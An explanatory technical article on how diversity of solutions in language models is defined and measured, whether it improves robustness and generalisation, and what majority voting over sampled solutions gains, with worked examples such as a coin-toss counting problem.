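# Diverse solutions in language models: effects on robustness, training data and generalisation

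## What counts as a different solution, and how is diversity measured?

A language model can often reach the correct answer to a mathematics or programming problem in several ways. Many researchers think that sampling many distinct solutions, or training on them, should make a model more robust and help it generalise better to unfamiliar problems. Testing that claim requires some agreement on when two solutions are distinct.

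If someone tosses a coin four times, how many of the possible sequences of heads and tails contain at least one head? Here are three correct solutions.

- *Case count.* One head can fall in 4 places, two heads in 6 ways, three heads in 4 ways and four heads in 1. The total is 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 15.
- *Reworded case count.* Sort the sequences by how many heads they have. Four have a single head, six have a pair, four have three, and just one is all heads, which makes 15 altogether.
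- *Subtraction.* Four tosses give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences. Only one of them has no head, so the answer is 16 − 1 = 15.

The case count and its rewording share few phrases, but a pupil who knew one would learn nothing from the other. The subtraction uses a different idea. With forty tosses, the case count would need forty cases, while the subtraction would still take two lines. Any reader can quickly group these texts correctly, but it is much harder to get a computer to do so for thousands of pages-long solutions.

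### Sampling, temperature and the stages of training

A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the problem and the text so far, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same problem can therefore produce a different solution each time. A solution, also called a reasoning trace, is the full text from problem to answer. Most draws only change a word, but a few, usually early ones, change the approach of the whole solution.

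Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which a model draws each token. The software divides the model's raw score for every token by the temperature, then turns the results into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and temperature 2 to about 67% and 33%. A higher temperature therefore increases variety indiscriminately, making arithmetic errors more likely as well as new approaches.

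The model learns the probabilities in several stages of training. In pre-training, it practises predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example responses. Training raises the probability of each token in an example, given the tokens before it. Some developers add a stage called mid-training after pre-training. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as extra training on high-quality or task-focused data, meant to improve particular skills while keeping the existing ones.

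Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is usually the last stage of training, and it needs no example solutions. The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each problem, and a verifier (a program or another model) decides whether to accept each one. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the case count and the subtraction the same reward, so nothing in the reward favours keeping both. Models often produce a narrower range of outputs after this stage, which researchers call diversity collapse.

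### Four things called diversity

Papers on the subject use the word "diversity" for at least four properties. Wording diversity is the difference between a solution, such as a count of cases, and the same solution reworded. Route diversity is how much the sequences of reasoning steps differ among correct solutions, especially solutions to the same problem. Problem diversity is how many different problems, and kinds of problem, a training set contains. The fourth property is how much a training set varies the situation or format in which it presents a lesson, such as an exam question, a conversation or a task with software tools.

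*Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inter-problem diversity, the variety of problems in a training set, from intra-problem diversity, the variety of solutions to each problem. A set of a thousand problems with one solution each has plenty of the first and none of the second. The paper notes that most work on selecting training data has pursued inter-problem diversity. If the size of the training set is fixed, increasing one kind leaves less room for the other. For example, 300 examples can cover 300 problems with one solution each, or 100 problems with three.

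Researchers who compare solutions by route use different criteria for when two routes differ. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or take different viewpoints, such as coordinates and pure geometry. Ju and colleagues don't count differences in the order of calculation, and they treat substitution and elimination as one method of solving simultaneous equations. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, define a route as the sequence of steps in a verified solution, so reordering the steps or adding a check makes a different route.

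People who apply the same definition also disagree. Lee and colleagues collected two independent verdicts on each of 80 pairs of correct solutions, from annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field. The two verdicts matched on 80% of the pairs, so an automatic measure of human judgement has no agreed verdict to reproduce on the other 20%.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

The most widely reported metrics in this field measure only correctness, which avoids the problem of deciding whether two solutions are different. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled attempt is correct. Pass@k, or coverage, is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

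Drawing k attempts once and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex programming model, drew a larger number n of attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averaged the result over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(8, 5) = 56 groups of pure failures among C(10, 5) = 252 groups in all. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778.

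Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average. With a success rate of 2/10 and k = 5, for example, the formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. The bias arises because the observed rate varies around the true one and the curve (1 − p)ᵏ bends upwards, so the variation raises the average estimate of the chance that all k samples fail.

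Pass@1 and pass@8 can rank models quite differently. Suppose a test has two problems, and model A solves each of them half the time, while model B always solves one and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Model A fails a given problem in all eight attempts with probability 0.5⁸, so its pass@8 is 99.6%. Model B's pass@8 is still 50%, because extra attempts don't help it solve the second problem.

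A is far better when a reliable verifier can pick out the correct attempt, but someone who needs one dependable answer and knows which kind of problem is coming might prefer B. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows this trade-off with a curve called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. Model A covers both problems at τ = 0.5 but neither at τ = 0.9, while B covers one problem at both thresholds. Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. As k grows, the weight shifts to the lowest values of τ, until pass@k measures only the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving.

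The best sampling temperature depends on k for a related reason. Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at temperature 0.2 and pass@100 at temperature 0.8 in a 679-million-parameter Codex model, which is small and long since superseded. Varied attempts are more useful at k = 100 because only one has to succeed, while a single attempt should be the model's safest.

Pass@k does not measure diversity, though that last finding can make it seem to. A model that solves the coin problem by subtraction every time, in the same words, scores 100% at every k. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a given k, this depends only on p, so the score is the same however the correct attempts divide among routes.

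Rath and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics, some with reinforcement learning and others by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct attempt. In all three runs of each method, the number of distinct final answers per problem fell under reinforcement learning and rose under fine-tuning, as did entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its choices. Yet pass@8 ended at about 91% and pass@32 at about 97% under both methods. Most of the gap in distinct answers arose because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers, and so fewer different ones. Among correct solutions alone, the share of distinct three-word sequences was still 15% lower after reinforcement learning. This is evidence about wording, from one small model, and the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three points in coverage, but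 the formula holds either way.

Measured diversity can also rise when coverage does not, as it did in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026). The paper tests a way of choosing ten solutions per problem that lie far apart, again on grade-school word problems. When the method chose for diversity alone, the share of correct solutions fell from 68% to 50%, while pass@10 fell only from 92.5% to 91.5%.

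Rath and colleagues point to UCC@k as a partial remedy. This measure, developed by other researchers, groups correct solutions by similarity of meaning and adds up the coverage of each group. On the coin problem with k = 8, a model that always subtracts would score 1, while a model that is always right but chooses evenly between subtraction and the case count would score just under 2. The score depends on the grouping, so someone must still decide when two solutions belong together.

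### Comparing the solutions themselves

The measures of diversity that take the least compute compare wording. Self-BLEU, as *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) defines it, scores each response by how many short word sequences it shares with the others, then averages the scores. A high average means low diversity. This measure would wrongly rate the two case counts in the coin example as fairly diverse.

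Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning more closely. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

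Embedding distance and word-based distance work poorly for solutions to a single problem, because the solutions all restate the same conditions, use the same symbols and end in the same answer. In the sample that Lee and colleagues gave their annotators, correct solutions to a typical problem had 61% of their words in common, and both measures became much worse at telling approaches apart on the problems with the most overlap. Light changes of phrasing or notation were also enough to push two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. In one real case, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but arranged the algebra differently, while a third used another mechanism in similar notation. The usual measures rated the two discriminant solutions as the more diverse pair.

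In *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a method in cognitive science where experts mark each pair of solutions as same or different by hand. They replace the experts with either embedding distance or edit distance (the number of characters one must change to turn one text into the other), and keep whichever performs best for each kind of problem. This is practical, but it makes the resulting number harder to treat as an independent measure of variety.

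All of these compare two texts at a time. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, summarises a whole set as an effective number of different items. The calculation runs as follows. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. Write the similarity of every pair into an n × n table K. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which for a table of this kind are never negative and always add up to 1. Then

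Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

with 0 log 0 counted as 0. Four identical solutions fill the table with ones. The eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 1. Four wholly dissimilar solutions give ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every eigenvalue is ¼ and the score is 4.

An ideal similarity function would give the three coin solutions a similarity of 1 between the case count and its rewording, and 0 between either of them and the subtraction. The eigenvalues would then be ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and the score would be 1.89, slightly below 2 because the two routes are not equally common. If similarity instead came from embeddings of the full texts, and these put every pair at 0.98, the same three solutions would score 1.08, barely more than one, so the score is only as good as the similarities used to compute it.

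Friedman and Dieng advise reporting a measure of quality alongside the score. This is sensible because four unrelated pieces of nonsense would also score close to 4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates. RRV and colleagues measured scores of 13.81 for solutions that a model had written by following different problem-solving heuristics and 10.95 for solutions from a stronger teacher model.

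Reasoning Path Divergence, a measure from Ju and colleagues, is meant to compare the methods of two solutions regardless of wording. A language model is first told to summarise each solution as three to five short steps that describe the method and leave out particular numbers. Software then computes an embedding for each step, matches each step in the shorter summary to the closest step in the other, and averages the distances. If three steps have nearest matches at distances of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.20.

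In one of their examples, the problem is to find the constant term of (x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² − 2x − 1)(x² + 4x + 3). One solution multiplies everything out, collects like terms and reads off the constant. The other multiplies only the constants, 1 × (−2) and (−1) × 3, and adds the results to get −5. The distance between embeddings of the two full texts is 0.015, at about the 44th percentile of all the pairs examined. The Reasoning Path Divergence between the two solutions is 0.259, at about the 87th percentile.

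In a broader check on 100 problems, each method picked the pair of solutions it rated most different, and a language model judged whether the two really used different strategies. Reasoning Path Divergence succeeded on 53% of problems, embeddings of whole summaries on 48%, embeddings of the full text on 40% and random choice on 27%. Those figures need some caution. The judge agreed with human labels on 78% of test pairs and leaned towards seeing differences that were not there. And in the larger collection from which the 100 problems came, a separate check found that for 58% of problems every available solution followed the same strategy. At that rate only about 42 problems in 100 would contain a different pair to find, so the judge behind the 53% was probably applying a looser standard. The ordering of the methods is more believable than the percentages. (What happens when a model trains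 on solutions selected this way is a separate matter.)

Taking the nearest match ignores the order of steps. It also ignores anything that only the longer solution contains. If one text does the case count and a longer one does the case count and then confirms it by subtraction, every step of the shorter text has a close match, so the divergence is near zero.

Zhang and colleagues also use the order of steps, but their route fingerprint comes from fixed rules rather than a language model. The rules split a solution into steps at blank lines, sentence boundaries and marker words, and give each step a type. For general text there are ten types, including setup, computation, deduction, verification, backtracking and exploration. A program then counts how often each type occurs and how often one type follows another. It also builds a tree in which an exploration step opens a branch, a verification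 step is a leaf, and a backtracking step returns to an earlier point. For large published collections, these counts and some further features of the text form a list of 1,738 numbers for each solution. The program rescales each number against the whole collection, compresses the list to 96 numbers by a fixed random projection, and measures the difference between two routes as the straight-line distance between their lists. Because the method makes no calls to a model, it runs on ordinary processors over more than two million solutions, which makes it attractive for selecting training data before reinforcement learning.

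The fingerprint captures the shape of the reasoning more than its mathematical content. Such rules could well label both the case count and the subtraction as computation followed by conclusion, and place them close together. A case count that ends with a line of checking might be placed further away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the distances can reflect wording and do not count distinct algorithms. Their comparison of two selections of 50,000 puzzle solutions, one chosen to be varied and the other to be uniform, supports this. Solutions to the same puzzle were about 2.3 times further apart in the varied selection, but the number of reasoning patterns used per puzzle was almost the same, 32 against 31.

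The most direct way to measure diversity is to have a strong language model group all the correct solutions to a problem by approach. Lee and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, which matched their human reference labels on 85% of pairs, and their conclusions held when they repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 5. They then used the groups to test five cheaper measures, including Self-BLEU, embedding distance and Reasoning Path Divergence, on 469 problems that each allow at least three approaches. The test was how often a measure gave the higher score to whichever of two sets of four solutions contained more approaches. All five measures did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but their success rate fell substantially for two against three and three against four. These measures can show that a model has more than one way of solving a problem, but they are a poor guide to how many it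 has.

Sorting by approach also gives an easily interpreted number, the average count of distinct approaches among, say, 16 correct solutions. This count does not account for approaches that the model never tries. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares a model's valid strategies with a reference set of human solutions from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. It reports the share of human strategies that the model recovers and the model's valid strategies that are missing from the human set.

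## Why would knowing several solutions make a model more robust?

A model is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. The change may be small, such as unusual wording, or the new problem may be of a different kind from anything in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). Variety in solutions might help for three main reasons. A model with several ways to reach an answer can use another when one fails. Training on varied solutions could keep a model from relying on a rule that works only for the training data. A model could also learn from the variation which features of a problem to ignore. All three ideas are older than today's language models, and each can fail in a different way.

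### A repertoire to fall back on

The idea of a fallback is clearest in work on simulated robots. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a forest that has several paths. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm may learn only the shortest path, and then it fails if something blocks that path. Someone who has often walked there also remembers some longer paths and can take one of those instead.

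In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects in an attempt. Kumar and colleagues train one network to hold several policies. The network receives an extra input z, say a number from 1 to 5, which stays fixed throughout an attempt, so each value of z selects a policy. The aim of training is to

maximise I(τ; z), subject to R(π_z) ≥ R* − ε for every z

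Here τ is the trajectory (the sequence of states and actions), R(π_z) is the return of policy z, and R* is the best possible return. I(τ; z) is the mutual information between the trajectory and the policy number, which measures how much an observer could learn about z by watching the robot. It is zero if all the policies behave alike. The constraint requires each policy's return to be at most ε below R*.

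The team first trains an ordinary policy to estimate R*. A second network, the discriminator, then predicts z from the robot's current state. The policy receives a bonus of log q − log p, where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct z and p is the probability of picking it at random. With five policies p is 0.2, so the bonus is 0 when the discriminator gives the correct policy a probability of 0.2, and log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, when it gives 0.9. The bonus applies only when the return is within ε of the best, so a policy that behaves unusually but does the task badly gets no bonus. In the robot experiments, ε was 10% of R*.

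Kumar and colleagues also define the robustness set, the collection of changed environments that such a repertoire should cover. An environment belongs to this set if its best policy meets two conditions. The policy's return in the original environment must be within ε of the best possible there, and the policy must produce the same trajectories in both environments. A fallen tree qualifies if the best path around it already existed and is only slightly longer. A tree that forces a detour three times as long fails the first condition, and ice that makes the same steps lead somewhere else fails the second.

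Every environment in the set has a best policy that is near-best in the original, and every near-best policy is the best one for some environment in the set. So a model that learned all the near-best policies would have a best policy for each of these environments. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least as many values of z as there are near-best policies. The robots had five values of z and moved continuously, so the theorem is only a guide to what should work there.

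The experiments used three simulated bodies: a "half-cheetah" running to a target, and a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper that had to move at a set speed. Training involved no disturbances. The tests added an obstacle, a brief force on one joint, or a temporary failure of some motors. Each of the five policies ran once in the changed environment, and the policy with the highest return ran five more times to produce the score.

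The method did at least as well as ordinary reinforcement learning for every combination of body and disturbance. Having several attempts explains part of the advantage, because five policies from ordinary training also beat a single policy in all but one combination. The method's further gain over those five is the evidence that diversity helps. Giving the bonus regardless of return usually produced equal or worse results, although it did better for the walker with failing motors. With large disturbances, every method failed on most tests. The averages come from only three training runs, and the team used one of the obstacle tests to help choose ε and the weight of the bonus.

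The individual policies' returns for the half-cheetah in one training run show how the choice works. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

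Policy 5 was the best without any force, but policy 1 was better at a force of 300 and policy 3 at 500. No policy did well at 900. Some of the differences are probably noise, since policy 3 scored higher with a force of 100 (−88) than with no force (−133). When the disturbance was an obstacle, policy 5 came first at every height, so having the other four policies didn't help.

The benefit of knowing several solutions depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose five routes lead to a town, and a landslide blocks each one independently with probability 0.3. All five are blocked with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so at least one stays open 99.8% of the time. If all five instead cross the same bridge, and floods close it with probability 0.3, at least one route is open at most 70% of the time, no better than a single route with the original landslide risk.

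Different solutions can also fail together because they share an error. If a model misreads "at least one head" as "exactly one head", both the case count and the subtraction will answer the wrong question, even if the model carries them out correctly. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of varied attempts by language models, gives a rough formula for how much correlation reduces the benefit of multiple attempts. If the successes of k attempts have correlation ρ, they count as about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent attempts. Five attempts count as about 1.7 when the correlation is 0.5, and as one when it is 1.

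The traveller also needs to find out which routes are open. Someone who must pick one of the five independent routes blind, and can't turn back, will arrive 70% of the time, the same as if there were only one route. Kumar and colleagues' method similarly relies on trials in the new environment to find a solution that works. A language model needs a substitute for these trials, such as a verifier that checks each attempt or a vote among the sampled answers. Without one, knowing several solutions is of little use unless the model can judge from the problem itself which will work.

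### Many rules fit the same data

Variety might also help earlier, by affecting which rule a model learns. Many rules usually fit the training data, but only some of them still work when conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

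One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, under 5%. A program that fits the model to early data will return one pair or another depending on where its search starts.

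The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones, so the usual test could not have identified the more robust copies.

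A rule that fits the training data but misses the intended lesson is called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem. Accuracy doesn't always require the shortcut, however. D'Amour and colleagues built 100 classifiers from BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared sentences about a man or a woman with sentences about people in various occupations. The correlation between the classifiers' ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The classifiers that relied on this association more were hardly more accurate at the main task. (A model that refuses harmful requests because of a few telltale words would be using a shortcut as well.)

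Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose learning several of the possible rules and choosing between them later. Their running example is a set of photos in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds would both label these photos correctly, but one labelled picture of a cow in a desert would show which is right.

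Their method trains a network with a shared base and two or more output heads that make separate predictions. All the heads must label the training photos correctly. On a second set of photos, which has no labels and includes cows on sand and camels on grass, training pushes the heads towards statistical independence, meaning that one head's answer gives no information about another's. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, a head that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background are exactly independent, because they agree on half the photos. Rewarding disagreement alone could instead produce a useless head that relies on the same features as the first and always gives the opposite answer on the unlabelled photos. Finally, someone labels a few of the photos on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that got the most right.

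The team tested this on bird photos where, in training, all the waterbirds appeared over water and all the landbirds over land. The score was each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Their method reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained models. Adding the same selection step to the ordinary pair raised its score only to 36.0%, because choosing between two models helps little when both have learned to rely on the background.

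The method needs unlabelled examples in which the shortcut and the intended feature predict different labels. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compares it with a similar method called D-BAT, and finds that results vary greatly with how often the two features agree in the unlabelled data, and that neither method is best in every case.

The problem is harder when the shortcut is the best guide to the training labels. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged suspicious. If the doctors knew things that the photos did not show, the most accurate classifier on that data has to use the ink. A search among near-perfect classifiers could then miss every classifier that ignores the ink.

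It is less clear how far this supports training on several solutions to one problem. Suppose a model sees many coin problems like the one above, always solved by subtraction. The intended rule is to count all the sequences and subtract those with no head, but a shortcut that subtracts 1 from the total fits equally well. The two rules give different answers when the question is how many of the 36 possible results of rolling two dice include at least one six. The intended rule gives 36 − 25 = 11, and the shortcut gives 35.

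Adding the case count to the training data might help, because subtracting 1 doesn't produce its steps. But the network might store the two solutions as separate templates and keep using the shortcut whenever it starts a subtraction. Adding the dice problem would expose the shortcut directly. So for shortcuts of this kind, the argument for problem diversity is stronger than the argument for route diversity. The argument for route diversity depends on the network using some of the same computation for both routes, so that what it learns from one corrects the other.

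### Learning what to ignore

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples while keeping the correct answer the same. Ideally, the examples vary in everything that doesn't determine the answer. To teach a model to tell cows from camels, one could paste each animal onto both grass and sand. The background predicts the animal every time in the original photos but no better than chance in the augmented set, so the model gains nothing by learning it.

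Some of the stress tests used by D'Amour and colleagues measure whether a model has learned to ignore changes that should not affect the answer. They introduce spelling mistakes, for example, or add the empty phrase "and true is true", and check whether accuracy suffers. A hundred classifiers scored within about one percentage point of one another on an ordinary test of sentence logic, but their scores differed much more on most of the altered versions. Ordinary training had not determined whether a model would ignore such changes. Augmentation is meant to teach models to ignore them by including them in the training data.

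For this to work, someone has to know which changes are harmless. Replacing "at least one head" with "exactly one head" looks like a small rewording, but it changes the answer to the coin problem from 15 to 4. The benefit may also be limited to the features that someone thought to vary. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to training robots in many hand-designed environments. The designer has to specify every kind of variation, and the policy may do poorly on any kind that training covered too narrowly. Their own method needs only one training environment, which is part of its appeal.

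The augmentation argument most clearly supports varying the wording of solutions. Training on both the case count and its rewording encourages a model to ignore the phrasing. The case count and the subtraction share only the problem and the answer. From these two solutions, a model might usefully learn to rely on the facts of the problem rather than the style of calculation. But it might also learn to recall the answer from the problem without using the steps in between. The augmentation argument gives no reason to expect the better outcome.

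### One model that holds all the solutions

The robots in Kumar and colleagues' experiments could try policies 1 to 5 in turn, but a language model has no numbered set of strategies to switch between. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, describe its responses as an entangled mixture of strategies, with no separate variable for identifying or controlling the one in use. Once an early token settles the approach, many later tokens are easy to predict.

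Altabaa and Lafferty try to give an already trained model a variable, z, for choosing between strategies. One component proposes a value of z for each problem, and another writes a solution given that value. Standard training tends to leave z unused, because the model can already predict its own solutions without it. They therefore give more weight to the tokens that the model finds hard to predict, since these tend to be where solutions diverge. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting and finding a path through a grid, the learned values of z corresponded to known strategies, and did so consistently across problems. They could also detect the strategy in the model's internal states before adding z. This suggests that one network can hold several distinct strategies, at least on tasks with a handful of well-defined methods.

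Shah and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model to follow a different strategy for each number placed at the start of the prompt. They reward a solution for being more probable under its own number than under the average of all the numbers. At test time, each attempt uses a different number. On grade-school mathematics, this raised pass@k by about 3% on average for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters without lowering pass@1, but a third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got worse. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they add the diversity bonus whether or not the solution is correct, a design that usually did worse with robots. The result is also not evidence of robustness to change, because it comes from extra attempts at a familiar kind of problem.

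Without a way to control which route a model takes, its first choice is partly a matter of chance, and variety can make it less accurate on some problems. Suppose route A solves any familiar problem with probability 0.8 and any unfamiliar one with probability 0.2, and for route B the figures are reversed. A model that always uses A has a pass@1 of 80% and a pass@2 of 96% on familiar problems, but only 20% and 36% on unfamiliar ones. A model that picks a route at random has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@2 of 75% on both kinds. If it tried each route once, its chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84%. The varied model does better on unfamiliar problems but worse on familiar ones, unless it can recognise which route suits the problem.

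When one network learns several methods, they all depend on the same reading of the problem and the same skill at arithmetic, so one weakness can make them all fail. On the other hand, practice on one method may improve steps that another also uses. A model can also try a second method within a single attempt, either to check its answer or because the first method stalls. This would give pass@1 some of the benefit of several attempts, provided the model detects when the first method has failed.

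If knowing several solutions helps because it gives the model more methods that might work, it should raise pass@k on unfamiliar problems much more than pass@1, unless the model has learned to choose or switch methods. The gain should be largest when the methods fail on different problems. It should disappear when the problems change in a way that affects something every method needs, such as understanding an unusually long question. Researchers can test this by grouping attempts by method and measuring how often the methods fail on the same problems.

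If varied solutions make a model more robust by ruling out shortcuts, pass@1 should rise on unfamiliar problems even if scores on familiar ones stay the same. Copies of the model trained with different random seeds should also score more alike on unfamiliar problems. Extra solutions per problem should matter less as the training set covers more kinds of problem, since the problems would then rule out most of the shortcuts.

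If the benefit is only that of augmentation, several rewordings of one solution should help about as much as several routes. A fair experiment on route diversity therefore needs a comparison group that trains on reworded solutions to the same problems, with the same number of examples and the same share of correct answers. It also needs a group that spends the same number of examples on new problems, because a gain over training on one solution per problem could otherwise come from the extra data alone. (The argument that varied attempts give reinforcement learning more signal to learn from needs experiments of its own, which follow a model through that later stage of training.)

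## What is gained by sampling many solutions to one problem?

The simplest way to use the variety in a model's solutions is to sample many for the same problem and reduce them to one answer, without changing the model's training. The answer can come from a vote on the final answers or from a verifier that checks solutions until one passes. Both methods raise accuracy on standard tests, but each has a limit that extra samples can't raise.

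### Voting on the final answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the voting method. At the time, models usually wrote a single solution by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Self-consistency instead samples several solutions, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The idea is that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers.

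In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The greedy solution subtracts 20 from 60 and gets 40. One sampled solution calculates 60 − 20 − 15, another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20, and both get the correct answer, 25.

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per problem, chose the most common final answer, and averaged the results over ten runs. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, this voting raised accuracy on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. In most cases, 5 or 10 samples gave most of the gain. Voting worked less well when the solutions came from beam search, which keeps several highly probable continuations and so produces similar texts. This suggests that variety matters, but doesn't show which kind.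 Because voting compares only final answers, it would help even if all 40 solutions used the same method but made different arithmetic mistakes.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority of five votes is right with probability

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346 = 0.683

If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.317. Adding votes widens the gap.

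| Votes | Each sample right 60% of the time | Each sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it. The vote therefore converges on the model's most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. If a model usually reads the coin problem correctly but sometimes makes mistakes in addition, voting will correct those errors. But if it reads "at least one head" as "exactly one head" 60% of the time, voting will settle on 4.

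When a problem has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, notes that voting can succeed even when only 30% of samples are right, provided the wrong samples are spread across different answers. For example, the right answer would win if seven wrong answers each had 10% of the samples. It would lose to a single wrong answer with 40%, however, so the survey's statement that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples is too strong.

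*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed for a reliable vote grows with the inverse square of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer the other 40%, the gap is 0.2, and the paper's formula guarantees a correct vote 95% of the time with 150 samples. For a gap of 0.02, the same guarantee takes about 15,000 samples.

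Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, both small models. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even when voting hurts most questions, because a question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one that it gets right half the time can gain up to 50. The share of harmed questions therefore makes voting look worse than it is on average, though the harm still matters to anyone who needs the answer to a particular question.

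It would help to know in advance which questions to vote on. Wang and colleagues found that agreement among the samples was closely related to accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a warning that an answer may be wrong. This relationship didn't hold on Bahuguna's harder questions. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least.

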